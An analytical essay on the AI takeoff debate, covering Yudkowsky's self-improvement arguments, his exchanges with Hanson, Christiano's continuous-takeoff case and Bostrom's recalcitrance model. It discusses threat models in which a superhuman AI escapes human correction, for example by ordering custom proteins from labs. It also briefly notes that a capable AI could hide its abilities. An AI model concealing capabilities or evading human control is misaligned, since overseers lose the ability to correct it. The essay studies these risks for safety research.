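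According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" from 2000 to 2006, and it replaced this wording only in 2007. A safe seed AI thus remained its stated goal for years after Yudkowsky had come to see an unsafe one as a threat to everybody. MIRI now argues that developers should stop all AI development until someone solves the problem of aligning AI with human values.

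### The argument that there may be only one attempt

Yudkowsky presented the danger to a wider academic audience in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. The safety argument that emerges from his work has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI's abilities may rise suddenly from below the human level to far above it.
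2. Good behaviour before the rise is weak evidence of good behaviour after it.
3. If an AI far more intelligent than people has harmful goals, they may be unable to stop it and try again.
4. So its developers have to get its goals right before the rise begins.

The chapter calls recursive self-improvement "the obvious reason" to suspect a sudden rise in an AI's abilities, but they could also jump without it. *Creating Friendly AI* had listed extra hardware and the speed of transistors as separate reasons, and human researchers might discover a much better training method. These causes could produce a single large jump, but a long series of jumps without further human help would require the AI to do the research itself.

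The chapter uses a story about a neural network to show why past success can mislead. The US Army wanted to use the network to find camouflaged tanks. It sorted the researchers' test photographs correctly but failed when the army tried it. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky noted that the story may be apocryphal but that such failures are a real problem. He applied the lesson to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to value human happiness. An AI that had learned to value smiling faces might please everyone while it was weak, then fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles once it was powerful enough. Hibbard replied that the comparison does not hold for reinforcement learning in general, because such systems keep learning from the results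 of their actions. Continued learning would help only if people could still correct the AI when they discovered its mistakes.

This second premise applies whenever an AI enters conditions that its developers could not test, whether because it rewrote itself or because a company trained a more capable model. It does not require the AI to deceive anyone. Recursive self-improvement makes the problem worse because the AI may no longer be the system that people tested.

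The claim that there may be no second attempt depends on how much power the AI gains. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they could not learn from one that killed everyone. If abilities rose slowly and many developers had similar systems, weaker AIs would probably fail first, and people could survive and study those failures. Even then, some system would be the first that people could not overpower, and no earlier test would have reproduced that situation exactly. The argument therefore still applies to a slow takeoff, but less strongly, because people would have more warnings and more practice. On his website Yudkowsky made a stronger claim, that the goals of the first mind able to improve itself may determine the whole future. That claim requires self-improvement to be fast and one project to pull far ahead of the rest, which Bostrom later called a decisive strategic advantage.

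Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to the conclusion in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that anyone who tried to make AI safe without a concrete design to work on would probably miss important things. He also thought the work would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the cautious project was unlikely to finish first. Another commenter answered that there is no point in finishing sooner with an AI that will cause a disaster. This is a good reason for a careful developer not to rush, but it doesn't resolve Legg's worry about other developers, because waiting protects people only if the others also wait or fail.

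## Yudkowsky's argument that a self-improving mind stalls or explodes

In blog posts written between 24 November and 5 December 2008, as part of his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky defended the first premise of his safety argument, that an AI's abilities may rise suddenly. He argued that an AI able to redesign its own thinking would probably either stop improving or pass the human level within weeks or hours. To improve at a pace people could follow, it would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", which he thought very unlikely.

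### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky began with how steady effort can produce sudden progress. One way is a cascade, in which one development makes a different one possible. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. He guessed that something similar had separated human ancestors from chimpanzees. Perhaps getting better at modelling other minds helped our ancestors model their own. That could have made language possible, which would have given an advantage to those who could outwit their rivals.

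In a cycle, the output of a process becomes the input for its next round. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The number k is the average number of neutrons from each split that cause another split. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. When the reaction took off, k was 1.0006 and the intensity doubled every two minutes. If k had been 0.9994, each neutron would have led to fewer than 1,700 in total, on average, before the chain died out.

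An AI might also have a k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the comparison is inexact, because one fission is much like another but an AI cannot make the same improvement to the same code twice. Its k could therefore fall as it used up the easy improvements, and reactor physics does not indicate how capable the AI would be by then.

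An insight is knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Insights can lead to other insights, but they don't form a cycle, since nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful.

In these posts, Yudkowsky uses "recursion" in a narrow sense, to mean a mind working on its own design. Suppose an AI stores its memories with a certain algorithm and someone asks it to write a better one. If it succeeds, it can adopt the new algorithm and do all its later work with a better memory. Yudkowsky also listed "magic", meaning advances that nobody can foresee. People in the nineteenth century, for example, could imagine flying machines but not nanotechnology.

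### Feeding results back into the design of the mind

To explain why recursion would be new, Yudkowsky divided the causes of any achievement into five layers:

1. The metacognitive level is the process that designs the mind. For people this is natural selection, and for an AI it is at first the programmers.
2. The cognitive level consists of the mind's own algorithms, such as those of the visual cortex, which people use without knowing how they work.
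3. Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to make discoveries, such as the scientific method.
4. Knowledge includes facts and theories, such as how gravity works.
5. The object level is the particular task, such as building a bridge.

People's achievements have fed back into the middle of this list. Farming supported more people, some of whom could spend their lives on a single subject, and science improved its own methods. But the brain stayed roughly the same. An AI that rewrites its memory algorithm treats the design of its own mind as one more task, so the bottom level feeds directly into the top one. Yudkowsky expected this to matter because he thought people greatly underestimate the cognitive level, which they cannot observe in themselves. He suggested that people have to look at a chimpanzee to see what different brain algorithms do.

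Several readers denied that this loop would be new. One argued that intelligence had long shaped human brains, because people choose their mates partly for their minds. Yudkowsky replied that mate choice only changes which traits selection favours, since nobody chooses a partner for a slight mutation in the visual cortex that will make a more useful mutation possible later. Another reader asked about a person who edits the genes that build the brain. Yudkowsky conceded that the effects on society could be enormous but expected slow returns, since scientists knew little about how genes shape brains and each generation takes about eighteen years to grow up. People could therefore close the loop in principle, but an AI could do it faster and, if its code was readable, with an understanding of its own design.

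An AI that can work on itself does not necessarily keep improving. Optimizing compilers, which make other programs run faster, gain little from optimizing themselves, and EURISKO had got stuck. Yudkowsky expected programmers to do most of the early work, as in his plan for a seed AI. He thought the fastest phase would begin once the AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject.

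### What recursion does to a growth curve

If someone owns a bond that pays $10 a year and spends the interest, they have received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If they instead use the interest to buy more bonds, the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky generalised this into a rule. If progress without recursion follows some curve y = F(t), where t is time, then progress with recursion follows dy/dt = F(y), so its speed depends on the progress already made.

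He illustrated the rule with an example that he called not "the tiniest bit realistic". In it, the engineers who design computer chips are simulated people running on those chips. Let y be the total thinking time they have had, and let F(y) be the speed of the computers they can build after that much thought. Faster computers let them think faster, so F(y) is also the rate at which their thinking time accumulates. How their progress unfolds depends on F.

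Suppose first that F has a ceiling, and the computers never run more than ten times as fast as the original ones. The engineers then gain at most ten years of thinking time per calendar year, so their total thinking time grows at most linearly. A temporary ceiling would only delay them. Yudkowsky imagined chips stagnating for ten years of the engineers' own time. If the engineers were already thinking a thousand times as fast as people, less than four days would pass outside.

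If computer speed instead grows exponentially with thinking time, so that F(t) = e^t, recursion gives dy/dt = e^y. Starting from y = 0, the solution is y = −ln(1 − t), and the speed of the computers is 1/(1 − t). They reach twice their starting speed at t = 0.5, ten times at t = 0.9 and a hundred times at t = 0.99. At t = 1 both y and the speed become infinite. In reality, physical limits would make F level off at some point, but Yudkowsky thought those limits were very high.

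The results are quite different if F(t) = ln(1 + t), which has strongly diminishing returns. Without recursion, progress reaches 2.4 after 10 years, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. With recursion, the equation is dy/dt = ln(1 + y). If y starts at exactly zero, it stays there, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If it starts at 1, it reaches about 22 after 10 years, 494 after 100 and 7,770 after 1,000. It keeps growing slightly faster than a straight line, without stopping or exploding.

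Yudkowsky mentioned almost the same function in an exchange with Hanson and said that when returns are sublinear, recursion makes growth slower than before. But with the logarithm, recursion makes growth faster once y is large enough, as the figures for 1,000 years show. Hanson objected that the model is "extremely stark" and omits what even the simplest models of economic growth include.

### Does a gradual takeoff need fine tuning?

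The logarithm is a counterexample to a strict reading of the claim that a recursive process must stall or explode. It would be a weak one if gradual growth disappeared as soon as the function changed a little. The table gives the time that y takes to grow from 1 to higher levels under five different rules, with time in years:

| Speed of progress, dy/dt | To reach 10 | To reach 100 | To reach 1,000 |
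|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no feedback) | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| ln(1 + y) | 5.5 | 29 | 177 |
| √y | 4.3 | 18 | 61 |
| y | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| y² | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Only the last rule reaches infinity in a finite time. As Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, if the speed of progress is proportional to any power of y between 0 and 1, growth is faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. This is true whether the power is 0.3 or 0.8, so such growth requires no fine-tuning. The "knife-edge" that economists describe in this family of equations is exponential growth, which requires a power of exactly 1. Yudkowsky's argument therefore fails as a claim about the shapes of curves.

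His reply to critics suggests that he was thinking more about speed than about the shape of the curve. He wrote that the whole analysis "just ends up saying" that an AI will improve far too slowly or far too fast to fall within the range of speeds that people find natural. In *Hard Takeoff*, the post of 2 December, he counted an AI as stalled if the improvements it had identified would take it another fifty years. By that standard, some of the gradual curves in the table are stalls. Others could become explosions at higher rates; if each rate were a thousand times higher, the logarithmic rule would take y from 1 to 1,000 in about nine weeks.

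This version of the argument is more plausible, but it depends little on recursion. The possible speeds of a machine cover many orders of magnitude, and human timescales are a small part of that range, so a speed chosen at random would probably fall outside human timescales. But an AI's speed is not random. People build the first versions, run the experiments and make the parts, as the AI developer Phil Goetz pointed out in comments posted as Phil_Goetz6. Early progress would therefore keep to a human pace, perhaps for years. Yudkowsky himself accepted that an AI that was bad at modifying itself might improve fairly smoothly as long as researchers drove the improvement.

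The wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* collects his remarks on this subject, including a later one about Go. He wrote that programs had been roughly as good as the best human players for only about "a week in late January". Human researchers built those programs, so Go is evidence that an AI can pass quickly through the human range, but not that it would do so by improving itself. Chess is a less favourable example because a program first entered human tournaments in 1967, and it took another thirty years for one to beat the world champion in a match.

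Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Yudkowsky thought "it would be really odd if it stayed exponential" once improving computers did the research. Readers objected that engineers already used computers to design computers, so chips might be a case of recursion that has neither stalled nor exploded. To judge how strong this feedback was, Yudkowsky proposed imagining a change in the engineers' computers and asking how much their progress would change. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use computers ten years out of date, the next doubling might take nineteen months instead of eighteen, which would mean the feedback was weak.

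A reader who had worked at Intel disagreed. He wrote that the time needed to design a chip depended closely on computing power because engineers had to simulate their designs. He was less sure about the manufacturing process, which relies on physical experiments. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily Intel depended on simulations. The feedback was probably stronger than Yudkowsky had assumed, but the doublings had continued at a fairly steady rate for decades. This record isn't a clean test of his claim, because people still did most of the thinking and the industry kept spending more to maintain the pace.

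### Goetz's objection: returns and feedback

Goetz wanted better support for the claim that recursion must stall or explode, which he called the most important and controversial part of the argument. His main objection was that knowledge builds on itself quickly only when people keep applying it to new subjects. He argued that researchers who keep working on one problem, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, get logarithmic returns and need exponentially more resources to maintain the same rate of progress. An AI that worked only on improving itself would, he thought, face the same difficulty.

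If Goetz is right about the returns, F is a logarithm, and the equation gives slightly faster than linear growth. His premise rules out an explosion in this model but doesn't imply that the AI will stall. The model also assumes that the AI's effort rises in step with its ability. If some improvements made the AI better at other things but not at AI research, growth would be slower.

Yudkowsky answered that logarithmic returns are typical of unintelligent search. Another reader, Michael Vassar, had observed that human chess players seem to improve steadily with practice, while a program needs exponentially more computing time to rise through the same rankings. This did not surprise Yudkowsky, because Deep Blue searched through sequences of moves, whereas Kasparov had learned regularities that let him ignore most of them. Yudkowsky thought that an AI somewhere between the two might need ten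 thousand times the computing power to improve itself ten times as fast, which would still be a considerable gain. But chess players improve steadily for only part of their careers, and the argument depends on returns holding up over a much longer range.

Goetz also thought the argument was convincing only if there was no negative feedback anywhere in the process. Negative feedback is anything that slows growth more strongly as growth continues, as overcrowding does in an animal population. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns. He suggested that bureaucracies hold back human economies because people are foolish and have conflicting interests. He argued that an AI would not have that problem, and asked why it "wouldn't just stomp on" any such mechanism it found.

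Goetz answered that every system grows until it is about as complex as it can manage. A more capable AI would have more complicated parts to coordinate, and its changes to itself would have more side effects to predict. This may be an example of the feedback Yudkowsky had asked for, and greater intelligence would not obviously remove it, because complexity would grow with intelligence. Neither offered a measurement. Goetz said he could accept a claim that an explosion was probable, but he wanted "equations worked out with specific numbers" for a claim that it was almost inevitable.

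Yudkowsky had said that nobody could calculate the course of a hard takeoff, because jumps and bottlenecks would upset any model. Goetz asked how he could then know that a soft takeoff was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that astronomers may not be able to predict the exact path of the asteroid Apophis, but they can still estimate the size of the "keyhole", the small region of space it would have to pass through to hit Earth. This reply is fair if one can estimate the size of the region. Astronomers can do so from the laws of motion, but there were no such laws for self-improving AI, and in the simple equations the region that leads to gradual growth is wide.

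### Finney's objection: what is a better memory?

Hal Finney, a professional programmer, questioned the example of an AI that writes itself a better memory algorithm. He asked what "better" would mean, since a new algorithm might store memories more efficiently but retrieve them less well, or give better answers more slowly. The AI might also work on the problem for some time and find no improvement. Finney wrote that there were few standard algorithms he would expect to improve significantly himself. He also wondered whether a better memory would make the AI fundamentally more intelligent or would merely be like a faster compiler.

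Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for. It would estimate how much each part of its mind contributed to its goals, using a common unit much as an economy uses prices. It could then decide whether faster retrieval was worth some loss of accuracy. He conceded that without this knowledge an AI would find it harder to rewrite itself, and that human programmers would probably control the pace of its development.

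The reply shows how an AI could choose between two versions of an algorithm, but it assumes that the AI can already trace the effects of a small change through a whole mind. Tracing those effects may be as hard as designing the algorithm. The reply also leaves Finney's other question open, because knowing exactly what would count as an improvement doesn't ensure that one exists or that the AI can find it.

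### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky thought the best evidence about returns to better mind design came from the history of the brain. Natural selection works without insight, by preserving small changes to existing designs when they help. He treated its effort as roughly constant, so if better brains had become much harder to find, each advance should have taken much longer than the one before. But he pointed out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*.

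The human brain is also only about three times the size expected for a primate of human body size, and the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, is about six times. Yudkowsky added that the human brain does not seem to need a thousand times as many genes as a chimpanzee's. He concluded that there had been "no diminishing returns" to the search for better brains, at least up to the human level. He saw no reason why an intelligent designer should do worse than evolution, a process without any intelligence.

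In Yudkowsky's equation, recursion turns linear progress into exponential progress. If progress without recursion accelerates even slightly, growing as t to the power 1.1, for example, recursion takes it to infinity in a finite time. Yudkowsky described the evolution of brains as linear or mildly accelerating and said he had heard people both assert and dispute the acceleration. The fossil record he relied on was therefore too uncertain to use for predicting whether recursion would produce steady exponential growth or an explosion.

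Goetz objected that humans may be an unrepresentative case. Conditions may have favoured intelligence for a time in one line of apes, and only a species that had become intelligent could ask how it happened. Such a species would see a history of success in its own lineage even if the search for better brains stalled in nearly every other. Vassar replied that this selection effect should have sped up all the unlikely steps that led to humans, back to the origin of life, and not only the last few million years. His reply is a reason to doubt that the effect explains all of the recent rise in intelligence, but one lineage still isn't a representative sample.

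The assumption of constant effort is also doubtful. Yudkowsky thought that selection for better brains might have grown stronger among human ancestors, partly because they preferred intelligent mates. If so, steady progress doesn't rule out diminishing returns, because stronger selection could have made up for improvements becoming harder to find.

Yudkowsky acknowledged a "loophole" in his argument. Even if returns held up for evolution, intelligent designers might meet diminishing returns, because they can pick the best opportunities first and may soon have only difficult ones left. He considered this a story made up to reach a comfortable conclusion and, like Chalmers two years later, saw no reason for the limit to lie near the human level. This is a good reply to anybody who predicts a halt at that level. But a critic who expects progress to slow gradually does not have to name a stopping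 point, and the evolution of the brain provides no data on minds more capable than ours. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed that each side state its assumptions about returns formally, so that historical evidence could count against them.

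## Hanson's objection that one project cannot outgrow the world economy

Hanson thought machine intelligence might make the whole world economy grow far faster, but he doubted that one small project would outgrow everyone else. In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent.

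Whether one project or the whole economy speeds up matters for safety, because rivals and courts may still restrain each firm if thousands speed up together. Hanson expected property rights and liability insurance to keep protecting people in that case. Yudkowsky was less hopeful, because AIs might trade improvements with one another while nobody could install a better algorithm in a human brain.

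### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks an investor for money. UberTool has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to repeat this process over many rounds. It will keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson pointed out that tools have always helped improve other tools, and that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. He asked what would persuade the investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

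Hanson thought Engelbart had come closest to trying this in real life. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Few teams have understood a major invention so early or in such detail, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights that a large community of builders and users accumulates over time. He asked why a small team of AIs should succeed where UberTool would fail.

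Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was "insufficiently recursive". If the tools made the team 50 percent more productive, and this led to further gains of 10 percent and then a final 1 percent, the total gain would be about 67 percent, far too little to compete with an outside world with a thousand times as many brains. Even the first gain might be smaller than expected. Cutting and pasting is easier than retyping, but most of the labour of writing takes place in the writer's head. If Engelbart overestimated the share of effort spent on retyping by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20 percent would shrink to 2 percent.

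Yudkowsky accepted much of Hanson's case, agreeing that a team cannot pull far ahead if it gets most of its progress from outside. If the team makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up the total by half a percent. He made an exception for a tool that is itself a mind and can take over more and more of the work that outsiders do. The argument therefore depends on whether an AI could replace all those outsiders.

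An observer in 1962 could have seen part of the difference between Engelbart's tools and such an AI, because a text editor plainly doesn't invent anything and leaves the hardest part of the job to people. But Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's optimism to people's tendency to underestimate the mental work they cannot observe in themselves, and someone judging a new AI project could make the same mistake. A better test is whether the second generation of tools arrives faster than the first. This test can reveal a weak loop early, but only after the loop has run at least once, so it would not have helped UberTool's investor.

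One reader thought UberTool had succeeded, in the form of modern computing and the internet. If so, the self-improvement happened across the whole economy rather than in Engelbart's laboratory, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's.

### Small insights, content and architecture

Hanson compared a mind to New York, which works well because of countless details that nobody fully understands. He argued that a new city in the desert with a better street plan would attract few people. He defined a system's architecture as its most important and least modular features, and its content as its many small, modular ones. He thought one AI could get far ahead of the world only through a long series of powerful architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough. In nine years as an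 AI researcher, he had mostly seen a few old architectural ideas return under new names.

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more major insights. His evidence was the size of the human genome. It holds about 750 megabytes, of which he took at least 90 percent to be junk, and its roughly 30,000 genes have to build the whole body as well as the brain. A genome that small is unlikely to contain a thousand deep principles of intelligence. Its size limits how complicated a newborn's brain can be, but not how much the brain must learn afterwards. A newborn becomes a scientist only after some twenty years of learning from other people.

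Yudkowsky also cited the chimpanzee as evidence. Its brain has almost the same areas as ours, and he argued that the five million years since the two lineages split was too short for evolution to add much complex machinery. Yet no chimpanzee does science, whatever it learns while growing up. A small change in architecture had apparently outweighed all the content that other species had accumulated. Hanson replied that the change may just have allowed people to pass on culture, which then accumulated for a million years, and he asked how many more changes of that kind remained to be found. He added that a group of people with somewhat better brains, alone in a forest, would still lose to modern society. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that one such change was possible, but neither man had a way to determine how many more there were.

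They also disagreed about Cyc, a project in which Lenat's team typed common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded that EURISKO stalled because it had too little knowledge, and Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky called nearly all of Cyc's knowledge fake. He argued that if someone replaced its English words with random symbols, nothing in the program would connect those symbols to the real world. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, judges him "obviously right" about Cyc, since modern systems don't need to import its facts.

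Hanson's broader claim about content has held up better. In December 2008 he wrote that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Language models do this by training on enormous amounts of human writing. Yudkowsky was right that a fairly simple learning system could absorb this content without anyone entering it fact by fact, and in 2011 he described an AI that would take what it needed from the internet. But if content is that easy to absorb, a rival can do the same.

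### Do improvements leak?

Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, including how much quality depends on a few crucial choices and how easily information leaks. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. They disagreed about how strong each factor would be for AI.

Hanson thought leaks would keep competing projects close to one another. Companies settle in Silicon Valley knowing that departing employees will take secrets with them, because they also gain secrets from other companies. A team may have thirty insights that its rivals lack, but the rivals probably have thirty of their own. Yudkowsky replied that AI programs of the time hardly ever used what other programs had learned. Two AIs that see the same apple may each store what they learn in a form the other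 cannot read, and an AI can change its own code more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different design. Hanson answered that this described academics, who gain little from compatibility, whereas commercial firms work hard to match common standards.

Yudkowsky also argued that organisations can keep secrets if they are willing to devote the resources to it, as the US National Security Agency does. But he weakened his case when he discussed brain emulations, detailed computer copies of human brains. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, had argued that a firm whose emulations ran 10 percent faster would soon control the market. Yudkowsky mentioned a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others and the worst still took ten years to go out of business. He conceded that a small lead would not win everything in practice, "but only because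 the market is inefficient".

Hanson also conceded that brain emulation could give one team a sudden lead. An emulation is useless until it is right, and then it works as well as a person. If computers were already cheap when a team solved the last problem, that team could suddenly run a great many copies. He thought this unlikely, but the concession shows that he objected to sudden local leads only where progress comes in small pieces.

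An isolated project would also need supplies. A member of the 2011 audience pointed out that even a fast-thinking AI would have to wait for mines and factories before it had weapons. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could design useful proteins and order them from laboratories that deliver within 72 hours. For a mind running a million times as fast as a human one, a 72-hour wait would be equivalent to more than 8,000 years. The AI would at first depend on outside suppliers, and people would have those 72 hours to notice.

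### Farming and industry as precedents

Hanson based his forecast of faster growth on three jumps he saw in history, the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. By his account, growth became a hundred or more times faster after each one. He estimated that the next jump would take a few years at most and leave the world economy doubling every week to every month.

He also thought that being first had mattered less each time. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about equally by farmers taking new land and by neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained something from starting early in the Industrial Revolution, but it did not take over the world. Hanson attributed this to knowledge becoming easier to share.

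Yudkowsky objected that human brains had produced the recent part of this record, so nobody could safely extend it to a world with a new kind of mind, and he said the same of Moore's Law. He considered the origin of life and the rise of human intelligence better precedents, and in both, one lineage took nearly everything. Hanson replied that economists had tested their concepts on many cases over decades, while Yudkowsky had invented his own.

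Three jumps are a small sample, and Hanson did not rely on them heavily. He put the probability that the pattern would fail at between a quarter and a half. To keep the chance of a sudden local takeoff, one way it could fail, below 1 percent, he had to think that such a takeoff had at most a 4 percent chance of happening even if the pattern did fail. Most of his confidence must therefore have come from his view of how innovation works.

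The motion debated at Jane Street was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did. The audience supported it by 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterwards, when many more people were undecided.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 Google's DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level at Go after three days of playing against itself. It used a single neural network and no human games, and it beat earlier versions that had learned from experts. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. He argued that discarding centuries of human Go knowledge had improved the program, and that one laboratory had built it without a market in specialised components. He also pointed to the speed of progress, since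 in about two years Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than any of them.

AlphaGo Zero did not rewrite its own code. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". But human researchers supplied the better design, as they had for earlier Go programs, so the case weakens the link between a sudden rise in ability and recursive self-improvement.

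Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computers had long been superhuman at sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and nobody had expected those tools to take over the economy. Broad abilities had always required complicated combinations of many tools, and he saw no reason to think this one was the last one needed. He had estimated that, at past rates, human-level AI might take centuries. That estimate now looks much less plausible, because less than nine years later a general-purpose model was writing most of Anthropic's new code.

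His caution about Go was reasonable. The game's rules are fixed and complete, so a program can generate as many practice games as it needs, whereas no company can practise running a business that way. In *AI Impacts' Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by a group that studies the future of AI, he said he might change his mind if he saw big, "lumpy" innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance, or evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

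### Christiano's case for continuous takeoff

Christiano made a new argument for gradual change in his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds", which defined slow takeoff by economic doublings. He argued that people who can build a remarkable machine could usually have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that the worse one would already have been valuable. Likewise, he argued, an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. He accepted that the result would be runaway growth, but expected people to see it coming. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, follows the dispute from Christiano's post to the exchange of late 2021.

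Yudkowsky answered that some inventions have no useful weaker version. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was the first that could fly, and nobody had a slightly worse atomic bomb the year before Hiroshima. He also returned to the example of chimpanzees. Christiano replied that natural selection had not selected chimpanzees for skill with technology, so large and easy gains could go unused until they arose by chance. AI companies constantly look for useful gains and should miss fewer of them.

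The reply is a good reason not to treat human evolution as a forecast for AI, but it applies only to gains that developers know how to look for. Yudkowsky pointed out that selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could eventually build nuclear plants. Developers might likewise reach a much more general ability while aiming at something else. He added that there might be little economic warning even if the technology improved smoothly, because regulators could delay useful products and a capable AI could hide its abilities.

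Smooth progress would not settle Hanson's question, either. Every project could improve along a smooth curve while one of them drew steadily further ahead.

### Leaders and imitators in 2026

By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models. The field is more concentrated than Hanson's economy of many specialised AIs, but it is not a single isolated project, since the leaders depend on outside chip factories and decades of published research. Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on the kind of AI these companies would build. In 2008 he doubted that anyone could make an AI that could replace a human biologist but couldn't learn many other jobs, and the leading models are general in this way.

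Imitators have stayed close behind the leading AI companies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model anyone could download was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The gap with the companies' unreleased models is presumably larger. Even so, no company has kept a large advance to itself for years, which favours Hanson's objection.

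The advantage of a three-month lead depends on the speed of progress, as Hanson told the Jane Street audience. If some measure of ability doubles every year, the leader is 19 percent ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of eight, and if it doubles every week, by a factor of about 8,000. Hanson forecast those last two rates for the world economy after the next jump. The followers would stay close only if their delay shrank as fast as the doubling time. Copying an idea may take a day, but training a new model that uses it still takes months. A company that expected such growth would also have a strong reason to stop publishing.

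## Bostrom's model of optimization power and recalcitrance

Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about how much of its progress an AI project could produce on its own. Bostrom made that share a term in an equation. He separated the effort put into improving an AI from the difficulty of improving it, and considered how each might change as the AI passed human level.

### From the 1998 essay to the book

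Long before Bostrom had a model of the transition, he expected AI to move quickly from human level to superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he mainly estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power. He thought the brain performed between 100 trillion and 100,000 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

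Bostrom then added a feedback loop much like Good's. Even without new software, processors that doubled in speed every 18 months would make a human-level AI think eight times as fast after four and a half years. AIs might also copy skills directly from one another. He presented this as a case for superintelligence by 2033, not as a forecast, and in a 2008 postscript he put the probability below 50 percent.

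His 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made the bolder claim that the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might be "a matter of days rather than years". He thought reaching the human level looked much harder than going on from there. He argued that a superintelligence could design better hardware and improve its own source code, and that the first one might have no rival. But the essay did not explain why the later improvements should come so quickly. Bostrom (2014) took up that question in a chapter of *Superintelligence* on the "kinetics" of an intelligence explosion.

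### The equation

The model has three quantities. I is the system's intelligence, O is the optimization power applied to it and R is its recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O / R

Optimization power is design effort weighted by quality, so ten skilled researchers supply more of it than ten beginners. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement by a given amount of that effort. Doubling optimization power makes intelligence rise twice as fast if recalcitrance stays the same, but leaves the rate unchanged if recalcitrance also doubles.

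Recalcitrance can rise or fall as work proceeds. Bostrom compared it to a jigsaw puzzle, in which the corners and edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain for them.

Optimization power comes from the system itself, the project that runs it and the rest of the world. The crossover is the point after which the system contributes more than the other two together. Bostrom treated an AI that designs a successor the same way as one that rewrites itself, so his model does not depend on Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that can read its own code.

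Takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has the tools of 2014. It ends when the machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. Bostrom distinguished three speeds by how much time people would have to respond:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments could negotiate treaties, and researchers could try one safety method after another.
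- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People could use the institutions they already had, but would have little time to build new ones.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. The outcome would depend almost entirely on earlier preparations.

A takeoff of six months is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms, though many other writers would call it fast.

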